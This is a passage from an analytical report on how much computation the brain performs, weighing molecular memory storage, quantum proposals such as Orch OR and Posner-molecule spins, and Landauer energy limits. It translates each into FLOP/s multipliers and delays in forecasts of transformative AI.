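The field also has a poor record of replication. In the 1960s several laboratories reported that extracts from the brains of trained rats could transfer what the rats had learned, but in 1966, 23 scientists wrote in *Science* that they could not reproduce the effect. No independent laboratory seems to have repeated the sea slug experiment.

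Attempts to replicate a related claim about roundworms have had mixed results. Coleen Murphy's group reported that worms that learn to avoid a harmful bacterium pass the avoidance on to several generations of offspring, through a small RNA that the bacterium makes. In 2025 Craig Hunter's laboratory reported that it could not reproduce the inheritance beyond the first generation of offspring. Andrés Vidal-Gadea's laboratory found it in the second generation as well. If the effect is real, RNA can carry specific information about one bacterium, but it does so by matching one of the worm's own genes, not through a general code for memories.

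In *An RNA-based theory of natural universal computation* (2022), Hessameddin Akhlaghpour shows that a few simple rules for cutting and joining RNA would be enough to compute anything a computer can. The RNA's folds mark which parts of an expression belong together, like brackets in algebra, and a separate enzyme could apply each rule. The required reactions all resemble ones that cells already perform.

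The proof shows only that such a computer is possible, and Akhlaghpour presents it as an invitation to look for one in neurons. A universal computer can also be slow. Typical enzymes complete about ten reactions a second. If every neuron had 1,000 enzymes editing RNA at that rate, the brain would make 10^15 edits a second. At 10 FLOP per edit, the multiplier would be 11. With a million enzymes per neuron, it would be about 10,000, so the idea could matter to a forecast. However, no experiment has yet found such an enzyme operating on a memory.

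### Erasing and restoring memories

If synapses hold memories, changing the right synapses should change what an animal remembers. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues tested this in rats in 2014. They used light to activate the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala, a region important for fear, while giving the rats a shock. The rats learned to fear the light stimulation. The team then stimulated the same fibres in a slow pattern that weakens synapses, and the fear disappeared. A fast pattern that strengthens synapses brought it back.

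Gallistel's side replies that weakening the synapses might have cut off access to a memory that the cell stored elsewhere. Similarly, unplugging a disk's cable makes its files unavailable until the cable is plugged back in, even though the files are stored on the disk.

An experiment by Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) is harder to explain in this way. They designed a light-sensitive protein that gathers at recently grown dendritic spines. After mice had learned to balance on a turning rod, the team used light to shrink those spines in the motor cortex, and the mice lost much of what they had learned. Shrinking spines in the same region that had grown during a different task did not have this effect. The loss therefore depended on which synapses the researchers changed.

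Other results suggest that memory depends on more than synaptic strength. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, just after the mice had learned to fear a particular box. The cells that had been active during learning did not develop the usual stronger synapses, and the mice showed no fear when they returned to the box. But when the researchers activated those cells directly with light, the mice froze, so some trace of the experience had survived. Ryan and colleagues think the trace lies in which cells are connected to each other, an explanation that still involves synapses but not their strength.

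In 2025, Johannes Gräff's group increased or decreased how strongly mice expressed a fear memory by altering the chemical marks on a single gene, Arc, in the nuclei of neurons involved in the memory. But the Arc protein helps control the number of AMPA receptors at synapses, so the gene may affect the memory by changing synaptic strength.

Together, the experiments suggest that connections store most of a memory's content, while molecules control how strong those connections are and how long they last. The Purkinje cell results are a credible exception for memories of short time intervals. Nobody has yet transferred or changed a detailed memory, such as where food is hidden, by altering molecules without also altering connections.

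### Why more storage need not mean more arithmetic

A synapse stores a number and also takes part in a calculation every time a spike arrives, so the synapse count affects both how much the brain stores and how many FLOP/s it performs. A molecular memory could add storage without a proportional increase in FLOP/s, because the cell would not have to read all of it at once.

Suppose a neuron kept memories in 1,000 RNA molecules, each 1,000 letters long. At two bits per letter, the molecules would store two million bits, about 40 times as much as the 47,000 bits held by 10,000 synapses at 4.7 bits each. If the cell read ten molecules at a time, at 50 letters a second each, it would read 500 letters a second. All the neurons in the brain would read 5×10^13 letters a second, so at 1 FLOP per letter, the estimate of the brain's computation would rise by 5%.

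This saving does not apply to a detailed simulation, which has to update everything it stores. In the tables that Sandberg and Bostrom compiled for the Future of Humanity Institute, adding proteins to a model of the brain's electrical activity multiplies the memory needed by 1,000 and the FLOP/s by 10,000. They expected $1 million to buy enough memory for the model with proteins by 2034, but enough processing power only by 2048, even on the faster of their two trends.

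Synapses also appear to have enough storage without extra memory in molecules inside the cell. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people learn about two bits a second while awake, or roughly 10^9 bits over a lifetime. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold nearly 500,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because his experiments did not measure skills such as seeing or walking, which may need far more storage than facts do.

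Extra storage can still push back the forecast date if an AI system has to learn the stored information. In Cotra's neural-network anchors, more parameters require more training data. If molecules held 40 times as much learned information as synapses but added no arithmetic per second, training compute would rise about 20-fold, a delay of 1.3 years at measured growth rates. If the arithmetic also rose in proportion, the delay would be 2.8 years. The hidden variables in Benna and Fusi's synapse model would probably cause neither delay, because they record a weight's history and don't have to be learned separately.

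## Proposed quantum effects in neurons

A program can describe dendrites and cell chemistry with ordinary numbers for voltages, concentrations and switches. Some researchers propose that neurons also compute with quantum states, which can require an enormous amount of arithmetic to simulate on an ordinary computer. No experiment has shown a neuron doing this. This section covers the proposals because one of them, if correct, would make every FLOP/s estimate of the brain meaningless.

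### Quantum chemistry and quantum computation

Every molecule in the brain obeys quantum mechanics, which determines the shapes of proteins and the speeds of their reactions. A program that models a neuron can use measured reaction speeds without calculating any of this, much as an engineer uses the measured strength of steel.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) mentions photosynthesis and the magnetic sense of birds as cases where quantum effects may be useful. The leading theory of the birds' compass is that the direction of the Earth's magnetic field changes how fast certain pairs of electrons react. A program could represent this effect as a reaction speed that depends on the field's direction.

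Quantum computation requires much more than the presence of quantum effects. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition, a combination of both described by two numbers called amplitudes. *n* qubits have 2ⁿ possible patterns of 0s and 1s, and their joint state can have a different amplitude for each pattern. A quantum algorithm changes the amplitudes so that those for wrong answers cancel out.

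A quantum computer works only while its qubits are isolated. If a qubit pushes a passing ion one way in state 0 and another way in state 1, the ion's path records the state and the amplitudes stop cancelling. Physicists call this decoherence. So anyone who thinks neurons are quantum computers has to show that they contain something that can act as a qubit, that it stays isolated long enough to calculate, and that the result affects the neuron's signals.

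### Collapse in microtubules

The best-known proposal is orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres across that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transport. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin, and *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) puts the number of tubulins in a neuron at 10^9. Penrose and Hameroff propose that tubulins act as qubits, and that many of them compute together until their superposition collapses into a single state. They also propose that each collapse is a moment of consciousness and helps determine whether neurons fire.

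Penrose thinks gravity causes the collapse. A mass in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways, and he argues that such a state is unstable. It should last for about:

t = ħ / E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass in superposition and with the difference between its two arrangements.

Hameroff and Penrose first set t at 25 milliseconds to match a 40-hertz brain rhythm that they associate with consciousness. According to McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, they calculated that a t of this length requires about 2×10^10 tubulins. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, the superposition extends over 20,000 neurons.

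In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose began to use much shorter collapse times, based on oscillations that Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group had reported in microtubules. If collapse takes a ten-millionth of a second, the tubulins need to stay isolated for only that long. But a faster collapse requires more mass, and Ma and Wang give the number of tubulins as 10^15. The theory therefore requires a superposition that is either long-lasting or extremely large.

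### How long a superposition could last

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly interactions within the brain would destroy quantum superpositions. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million ions in two places at once. Collisions with water and other ions would end this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. Even if only one ion crossed, the superposition would last about 10^-14 seconds, while thought and speech take hundredths of a second or more.

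For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a disturbance in the pattern of charge that travels along the tube, and asked how long it could be in two positions at once. He ignored collisions and counted only the electrical pull of the nearest ion:

τ = a³ × √(mkT) / (K × N × q² × s)

The time τ depends on the distance a to the ion, the ion's mass m, the thermal energy kT, the electric force constant K, the number N of elementary charges in the kink, the size q of each charge, and the distance s between the kink's two positions. With Tegmark's inputs, τ is about 10^-13 seconds.

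Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Orch OR does not involve kinks, and they recalculated the time with different inputs.

| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | a kink in the tube's pattern of charge | the states of individual tubulins |
| Distance between the two states | at least 24 nanometres | about 10^-15 metres, the scale of an atomic nucleus |
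| Source of the electric force | about 1,000 elementary charges | the uneven spread of charge within tubulin |
| Weakening of the force by water | none | tenfold |
| Resulting time | 10^-13 seconds | 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds |

Most of the disagreement comes from the assumed distance. Reducing it from 24 nanometres to the width of an atomic nucleus lengthens the decoherence time by about seven orders of magnitude, out of a total difference of eight or nine.

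Tegmark used a model that Hameroff and Penrose had not proposed, but the distance that Hagan and colleagues substitute for his is hard to defend. They describe a tubulin that shifts by about a tenth of its radius, or roughly 0.2 nanometres, when it changes shape. In their calculation, they instead use the width of an atomic nucleus because that gives the largest gravitational energy. However, a nearby ion responds to electric charge, which moves with the protein. Using 0.2 nanometres in their formula reduces the decoherence time to about 10^-10 seconds.

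A more general difficulty is that tubulins must respond differently to a neighbour's 0 and 1 to compute anything. A superposition of two states that differ by the width of an atomic nucleus lasts a long time because both states affect their surroundings in nearly the same way, so neighbouring tubulins would also respond to both in nearly the same way.

Hagan and colleagues raise a better objection about temperature. In Tegmark's formula, cooling the system makes its quantum state disappear faster, whereas in experiments cooling makes it last longer. The discrepancy arises because Tegmark made the simplifying assumption that the ion's position was as definite as quantum mechanics allows, and a colder ion has a less definite position. This simplification makes the formula unreliable near absolute zero, but it does not show that the result is wrong at body temperature. The formula Hagan and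 colleagues use has the same flaw.

They also suggest that a gel of the protein actin surrounds microtubules during a computation and keeps ions ten times further away, which would extend the decoherence time to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds. The gel would then liquefy so that the result could reach the rest of the cell. Tegmark also argues that any quantum system in the brain decoheres as soon as it communicates with neurons, but this would do no harm if the computation had already finished, just as engineers can safely measure a quantum computer's qubits at the end of a calculation. But the gel's isolating effect is a conjecture.

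In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber dispute parts of both calculations. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence but that some other quantum process in the brain remains possible. The physicist Henry Stapp had already proposed one. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), he replied to Tegmark that his theory depends on decoherence and does not use the effects that quantum computers rely on. Stapp's theory therefore gives no reason to raise a FLOP/s estimate.

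Ma and Wang consider coherence times of 10^-8 to 10^-6 seconds reasonable for microtubules, partly because experimenters have seen excited states in them last about 10^-8 seconds. However, a molecule can keep its energy long after it has lost its superposition. Tegmark suspected that many of the optimistic claims came from confusing the loss of energy with the loss of coherence.

### The underground test of collapse

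Penrose's formula gives only the lifetime of a superposition. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently arrived at a similar formula and added a full account of how collapse happens. In his model, collapse jostles particles at random, so charged particles should emit faint radiation.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this glow with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). The expected amount depends on a length, R₀, that describes how sharply the theory resolves a particle's mass. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the expected number of events. If R₀ is the natural spread of a nucleus in the germanium, about 5×10^-12 metres, the formula gives about 140,000 events over the 62-day run. The detector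 recorded 576, and known sources of radiation accounted for about 506.

The result means R₀ must be at least 11 times larger than the natural spread. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, has since raised that minimum about eightfold. A larger R₀ slows collapse, which counts against Orch OR. McQueen discusses a 2022 analysis by Derakhshani and colleagues, who kept the collapse time at 25 milliseconds and used an R₀ that the experiment allows. The brain would then need 4×10^23 tubulins in superposition, spread over 4×10^17 neurons, which is four million times as many neurons as it has.

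McQueen accepts this calculation but points out that nobody had advocated the version of Orch OR that it refutes. Penrose thinks collapse acts backwards in time, so that a particle was always roughly where it ends up and never gets a jolt. There would then be no radiation to detect. He has not worked out the mathematics of this. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, agree that the experiment did not test Penrose's lifetime formula. To test it, physicists would have to put something like a small mirror in two places at once and watch the superposition end, which they cannot yet do.

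Gravity may therefore still cause collapse. But this would support Orch OR only if tubulins stayed in superposition long enough for gravity to collapse it, and the decoherence calculations suggest they do not.

### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by interfering with quantum effects in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They gave eight rats such a drug and timed how long the rats took to lose the ability to right themselves under the gas isoflurane. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after receiving the drug than they had before. The people timing them did not know which injections contained the drug.

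The main weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the effect of the drug is hard to separate from the effect of repeated anaesthesia. Four rats repeatedly anaesthetised without the drug also slowed down, by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions. Khan and colleagues estimate that repetition added at most 40 seconds in the main experiment. But without eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the total increase is only 13 to 43 seconds, so repetition might explain all of it. Giving another group of rats dummy injections on the same schedule would have separated the two effects.

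The effect may still be real. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 mouse study broadly replicated it with other drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that did the rat study, calls the result a dramatic confirmation.

Even if the effect is real, it could have a classical explanation. Neurons use microtubules to carry supplies to their synapses, and Khan and colleagues accept that disturbing this transport could reduce neural activity. Isoflurane also acts on several other proteins. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that the gas opens a channel that releases calcium inside cells, and links the channel to anaesthesia using mice with an altered version of it. The rat experiment did not test the classical explanations, and it would support Orch OR only if they failed.

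### Nuclear spins in calcium phosphate

In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a better-protected qubit, the spin of a phosphorus nucleus. Spin makes the nucleus act like a tiny magnet, and electric fields barely disturb it. Fisher suggested that when an enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphates, their phosphorus spins become entangled, meaning that neither has a separate state. The phosphates then join with calcium to form Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates. If two entangled Posner molecules end up in different neurons, they could break apart together and release their calcium, which would make both neurons release neurotransmitter at the same moment.

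For this to work, the spins have to stay entangled while the molecules travel. Fisher expected the entanglement to last for hours or longer. In 2018 Player and Hore calculated that magnetic interactions between the nuclei would limit it to 37 minutes under ideal conditions, and they thought the true figure was much lower. Later calculations suggested that Posner molecules are less symmetrical than Fisher assumed, which shortens the time further. Shivang Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2023 that smaller clusters with four phosphates would be better qubits. Nobody has observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule, even in a test tube.

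The proposal is easy to test because isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry but can have different nuclear spins. Swapping one isotope for another should therefore affect neurons only if spin does. Ma and Wang review the results of these tests.

| Experiment | Result | Explanations other than Posner molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-6 or lithium-7 in an animal model of mania (2020) | different effects on behaviour | lithium-7 is 17% heavier, which can change reaction speeds and movement |
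| Lithium isotopes and calcium phosphate in a test tube (2023) | small differences in how clusters form | the difference in mass, which the researchers themselves favour |
| Xenon isotopes as anaesthetics in mice (2018) | isotopes with spin were less potent | reactions between pairs of electrons |
| Calcium-43 or calcium-40 injected into mouse brains (2020) | both reversed the deepening of anaesthesia equally | – |

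The calcium result counts against Fisher's proposal, because calcium-43 has a nuclear spin and calcium-40 does not, and a magnetic nucleus inside a Posner molecule should disturb its neighbours. The xenon result is the most interesting of the positive ones, since the isotopes differ in mass by only a few per cent. But xenon is not part of a Posner molecule. If spin changes xenon's potency, it most likely does so through an ordinary reaction whose speed depends on spin, and a program could represent that with one number.

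In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez reported a signal in brain scans, in time with the heartbeat, that they thought only entangled spins could produce. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could cause similar signals. According to Ma and Wang, no independent group has published a replication.

### Light in protein networks

Tryptophan, a building block of proteins, absorbs and emits ultraviolet light, and microtubules contain it in regular patterns. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tens of thousands of tryptophans in a microtubule network can emit light collectively, an effect called superradiance. The molecules share the energy of a single photon and release it faster than one molecule would alone.

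Superradiance is a real quantum effect that happens at room temperature, but it is much simpler than quantum computation. If 10,000 molecules share one unit of energy, the energy could be in any of 10,000 places, so describing the state takes 10,000 amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. Describing a general state of 10,000 qubits would take 2^10,000 amplitudes.

The distances are also short. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites experiments in which energy moved 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, less than the length of one tubulin. Two anaesthetics reduced this distance by 12 to 15%. Hameroff's supporters count the reduction as evidence for Orch OR, but the experimenters attributed it to a change in how the surroundings weaken electric forces.

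In 2025 Philip Kurian, one of the superradiance researchers, published an estimate of how much computation all life on Earth could have performed. He used a physical limit on how many times a second a system can change state, which is four times the system's energy divided by Planck's constant. For one photon of ultraviolet light, the limit is about 4×10^15 changes a second. But the limit applies to all matter, including a warm stone, which computes nothing useful yet has a far higher limit than the photon because it has far more energy.

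The brain's energy supply gives a more relevant figure. If the brain used 1% of its 20 watts to make ultraviolet photons, at 7×10^-19 joules each, it would make about 3×10^17 a second. If each photon carried a signal that took 1 FLOP to process, the multiplier would be about 300. This estimate is very generous, because the light experimenters have detected from brain tissue is extremely faint.

### Counting tubulin switches

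The largest published figures for microtubules do not depend on quantum mechanics at all. Hameroff and Penrose also describe a microtubule as a classical automaton, in which each tubulin switches between two states according to the states of its neighbours. Their example uses ten million steps a second:

- one neuron: 10^9 tubulins × 10^7 steps per second = 10^16 operations per second
- whole brain: 10^16 × 10^11 neurons = 10^27 operations per second

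On this count, a single neuron performs ten times as many operations as the baseline's central value for the whole brain. Ma and Wang estimate that the brain has 10^19 tubulins instead of 10^20, which would lower the total to 10^26.

Jack Tuszyński, who worked with Hameroff on the reply to Tegmark, estimated 10^21 operations per second in 2006. With 10^20 tubulins, that is ten operations per tubulin per second. Hameroff's figure is a million times higher, and the assumed switching rate can account for the whole difference. That rate is the least certain input. Reports of the fast oscillations come mainly from Bandyopadhyay's group, and other laboratories have not yet established that they occur reliably in an intact brain. If every switch erased a bit, 10^27 switches a second would need about three million watts even at the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that erasing a bit releases.

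Both totals are counts of parts, like the number of transistors in a graphics chip. A tubulin's state matters to a brain estimate only if it changes what the neuron does. At one spike a second, Hameroff's figure implies 10^16 state changes for every spike. Microtubules also occur in skin and liver cells, where nobody suggests that they perform 10^16 useful operations a second. Hameroff and Penrose reply that microtubules in neurons are unusually stable and are specially arranged in dendrites. This might make them better at storing information, but it doesn't show that they process it at ten million steps a second.

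Tuszyński's figure is at the upper limit of what Carlsmith thought the brain's tasks were likely to require, and Hameroff's is a million times higher.

### Why a quantum computer has no FLOP/s rating

If tubulins or nuclear spins did form a quantum computer, the amount of ordinary computation it could replace would depend on the problem, so counting their operations would not give its equivalent in FLOP/s.

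| Task | Steps on an ordinary computer | Steps on a quantum computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a million numbers | 10^6 | about 10^6 | about 1 |
| Finding one item in an unsorted list of a million | 500,000 on average | 800 | 600 |
| Finding one item in an unsorted list of 10^12 | 5×10^11 on average | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| Factoring a very large number | grows faster than any power of its length, with the best known methods | grows roughly as the cube of its length | no upper limit |

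Simulating a quantum system can take far more computation than doing the same task on an ordinary computer. In general, each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes needed to describe the system, so thirty qubits have about 10^9 and fifty have about 10^15. For the 2×10^10 tubulins in the original version of Orch OR, the number of amplitudes would have about six billion digits, and no computer could store them all. But if the tubulins were using those amplitudes to add numbers, a pocket calculator could do the same job. Some quantum processes with a lot of entanglement are also easy to simulate, because they use only a restricted set of operations.

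Under Fisher's proposal, the compute needed for a simulation depends heavily on how many molecules are entangled together. Two Posner molecules have 12 phosphorus spins, whose joint state has 4,096 amplitudes. At 10 FLOP per amplitude, simulating one event in which the two molecules bind takes about 40,000 FLOP. If this happened once a second in every neuron, the total would be 4×10^15 FLOP/s. If it happened at each of 10^14 synaptic events a second, the total would be 4×10^18 FLOP/s. But if ten molecules were entangled together, they would have 60 spins and about 10^18 amplitudes, and simulating a single event would take about 10^19 FLOP.

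Even if neurons use quantum effects, a program that needs less compute than a quantum simulation might be enough. In Fisher's proposal, entangled molecules make two neurons release neurotransmitter at the same time. A program that simulates both neurons can reproduce this by drawing one random number and using it for both.

Without the gel, the most favourable calculation of decoherence for Orch OR gives a superposition that lasts 10^-4 seconds, which is enough time for 1,000 steps if each takes 10^-7 seconds. If the steps were used for simple arithmetic, each neuron would perform 10^7 operations a second, and the brain 10^18. If they were used for searching, 1,000 steps would be enough to search a list of about 1.6 million items, which would take an ordinary computer 800,000 checks on average. With 10,000 searches a second in every neuron, the ordinary equivalent would be 8×10^20 FLOP/s,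 800 times the arithmetic figure for the same hardware.

Both figures assume that the steps are almost free of errors. Hagan and colleagues suggest that microtubules might correct errors along the spiral paths in their walls, but nobody has shown that they do. If the superposition lasted only 10^-13 seconds, as Tegmark estimates, it would end long before the first step.

The table lists the proposed quantum effects in the same units as the classical mechanisms. The delays assume that there is nothing extra to learn and that growth in computing stays constant, so the longest delays are underestimates.

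| Proposal | FLOP/s for the brain | Multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner pairs, one event per neuron per second | 4×10^15 | 5, including the baseline | 8 months |
| Ultraviolet signals using 1% of the brain's power | 3×10^17 | 300 | 2.4 years |
| Quantum arithmetic in microtubules | 10^18 | 1,000 | 3 years |
| Posner pairs, one event per synaptic event | 4×10^18 | 4,000 | 3.5 years |
| Quantum search in microtubules | 8×10^20 | 800,000 | 6 years |
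| Tuszyński's count of microtubule operations | 10^21 | 10^6 | 6 years |
| Hameroff's count of tubulin switches | 10^27 | 10^12 | 12 years |
| Penrose's non-computable process | no figure | undefined | undefined |

On present evidence, the best multiplier for quantum effects is 1. None of the rows is a good central estimate, because each assumes that a process nobody has found in a living brain runs in every neuron and constantly does useful computation.

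### If understanding is not computable

Penrose thinks human understanding involves something that no computer could do, however fast it was. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, and a computer could check the proofs, then there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so cannot be following those rules. Since this works for any such set of rules, he concludes that mathematicians are not following rules at all.

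The usual objection is that the mathematician has to know the rules are consistent, because Gödel's statement is true only if they never lead to a contradiction. Consistency may be obvious for a simple set of rules, but nobody could check it for a complete description of a human brain, with billions of learned connections. Mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes believe contradictory things, so the rules that describe them might be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply.

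An ordinary quantum computer would not support Penrose's argument, because a classical computer with enough time and memory can solve all the same problems, though some more slowly. Standard quantum mechanics also makes measurement outcomes random, and a program can imitate that with random numbers. Penrose therefore needs a new law of physics in which the result of a collapse is neither random nor computable. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) points out that this means Orch OR is not an application of established quantum mechanics. Penrose and Hameroff expect the new law to come from a theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity, but physicists have not agreed on such a theory.

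If Penrose were right, no computing speed would be enough for AI to match some human abilities. If dendrites instead took more arithmetic, 10^15 FLOP/s would be too low, but a forecaster could apply a multiplier to Cotra's model and add years to the forecast. A forecaster who gave Penrose's idea a 1% chance would assign 1% of the probability to AI never matching some human ability and leave the rest of the forecast unchanged.

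Even this might overstate the effect on a forecast of transformative AI. A person answers a limited number of questions in a lifetime, and a computer could in principle store all the answers in a table, so no finite test can show that an ability is non-computable. A test can show at most that people solve some kind of problem that programs keep failing at, but programs on ordinary chips now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. An AI system could also transform the economy without the insight that Penrose has in mind.

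### Which human abilities might show a quantum advantage

If the brain were a quantum computer, people should be unusually good at the problems where quantum algorithms help most. Factoring is the clearest case, but most people cannot factor a four-digit number in their heads without trying one divisor after another. They also cannot predict how a molecule's electrons will behave, although simulating quantum systems is the most natural use of a quantum computer.

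Searching is a fairer test, because brains do it all the time. The time a quantum search takes grows with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items should take only twice as long. Psychologists have measured how long people take to find a target in a crowded picture. When the target stands out by colour alone, the number of other items hardly affects the time, which an ordinary parallel process can explain. When people have to look for a combination, such as a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, the time typically grows in proportion to the number of items, as it would in an ordinary search. Slow attention or eye movements could hide a quantum process, but then it would not make the person any faster.

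People are much better at recognising faces, understanding speech and learning from a few examples than they are at factoring, and no known quantum algorithm gives a large advantage at the first three tasks. To justify raising the brain estimate, supporters of quantum computation in neurons would need to name a task on which people's performance improves with problem size in a way that ordinary algorithms cannot match, and none of the proposals includes one.

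## What energy and noise allow

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits the computation possible inside its neurons. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. If each step of the brain's computation erases at least one bit and takes no more than one FLOP to reproduce, that minimum implies a ceiling of roughly 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s. Computation that erases almost nothing would not be bound by this ceiling, but there is no evidence that neurons compute this way. Some estimates for molecules and microtubules exceed the ceiling by many orders of magnitude. Measurements of how neurons use energy suggest a lower ceiling, and noise limits how much fine detail can affect a cell's output.

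### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing one bit must release. Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has only one possible value. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the surroundings have to gain the disorder that the bit loses, and they gain it as heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

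Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase a bit is about 3×10^-21 joules. The physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* that cold weather doesn't lower this minimum, because the brain's heat has to leave through the skull and blood. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this energy gives a maximum of about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second.

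*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a higher figure, 1.6×10^22. It uses 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit, the value Landauer's formula gives with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.30) instead of the natural logarithm (0.69), so the difference is probably due to a slip.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one. With eight-bit numbers, it turns 16 bits into eight, so a computer that doesn't save an input erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could therefore perform about 9×10^20 eight-bit FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites an analysis in which the most efficient digital multiplier erases 512 bits per eight-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19. He gives this figure little weight because an analogue circuit can multiply two numbers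 with four to eight transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000.

These figures describe a computer with the brain's energy supply. They set an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain only if the smallest useful operation in a brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP can reproduce that operation. If both conditions hold, 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible, partly because several physicists did. Riedel points out that brains have to discard a great deal of information. For example, the brain has to reduce trillions of photons scattered from an approaching rock to a choice between dodging left and right. The physicist Jared Kaplan, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, expects about one erased bit per operation, because computing systems rarely do many complicated things with a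 bit before discarding it.

Kaplan thinks the brain's actual computation is so far below the limit that using the limit to cap it is like using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He also doubts that much computation happens inside neurons, because neurons are similar across species. If human neurons do a lot of internal computation, he argues, then either the neurons of very simple animals do too, or the ability evolved later, at a point somebody should be able to identify.

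In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, accepts the calculation as a rough first pass but says a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's formula applies to the fall in disorder at each step of a calculation, but a brain constantly takes in new information and performs many calculations at once. Still, he thinks anyone who claims the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to answer the argument.

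### Computing without erasing

The argument has a gap, because a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits. If it adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, it loses the inputs, but if it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5. Any calculation can be built from reversible steps like this. The leftover numbers pile up, but the program can copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear them. According to Riedel, a method that Charles Bennett published in 1989 does this while taking at most two or three times as long.

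Factoring shows how much arithmetic could avoid the limit. Each product of two primes comes from only one pair of primes, so the product and the pair contain the same information. Getting from the product to the primes therefore requires no erasure, even though it can take an enormous number of steps.

Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves any energy in the end, since the machine has to erase its old input and everything it stored before it can start again. Riedel thinks this objection is weak, because most interesting calculations use far more memory partway through than at the start or finish. Suppose every neuron receives 100,000 bits a second and erases only those. The whole brain would then erase 10^16 bits a second, which takes at least 0.03 milliwatts. The Landauer limit would therefore barely constrain a brain that computed reversibly. Quantum computers also work reversibly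 until someone measures the result, so the limit does not exclude the quantum proposals either.

Reversible computing is hard in practice because every part of the computer has to waste almost no energy. A V100 chip uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP. Neurons look like poor candidates too. They send chemicals by diffusion, which cannot run backwards without outside help. Kaplan also notes that any system that boosts its signals above the noise produces waste heat.

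Michael Frank, who designs reversible computers at Sandia National Laboratories, is the most cautious of the physicists. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, he says that chemical reactions close to equilibrium, such as those that keep a cell's chemistry stable, might do something useful while using less energy per step than the Landauer minimum. He knows of no evidence that supports this or rules it out. He expects that such reactions would have only a small effect on the computation needed to simulate a brain, because they would probably be slow and subtle. Paul Christiano adds that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

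### How many molecular switches the brain can afford

Cells power most of their work by splitting a molecule called ATP. Splitting one molecule releases about 10^-19 joules, roughly 36 times the Landauer minimum. So if a computation uses at least one ATP molecule per step, the brain's rate of ATP use limits the number of steps per second more tightly than the Landauer minimum does.

| Basis of the estimate | ATP molecules per second, whole brain |
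|---|---|
| Glucose consumption (Lennie) | 1.3×10^20 |
| 20 watts divided by 10^-19 joules | 2×10^20 |
| Rodent grey matter, 2.2×10^9 per neuron | 1.9×10^20 |
| *Cytoskeletal Signaling* | 5×10^20 |

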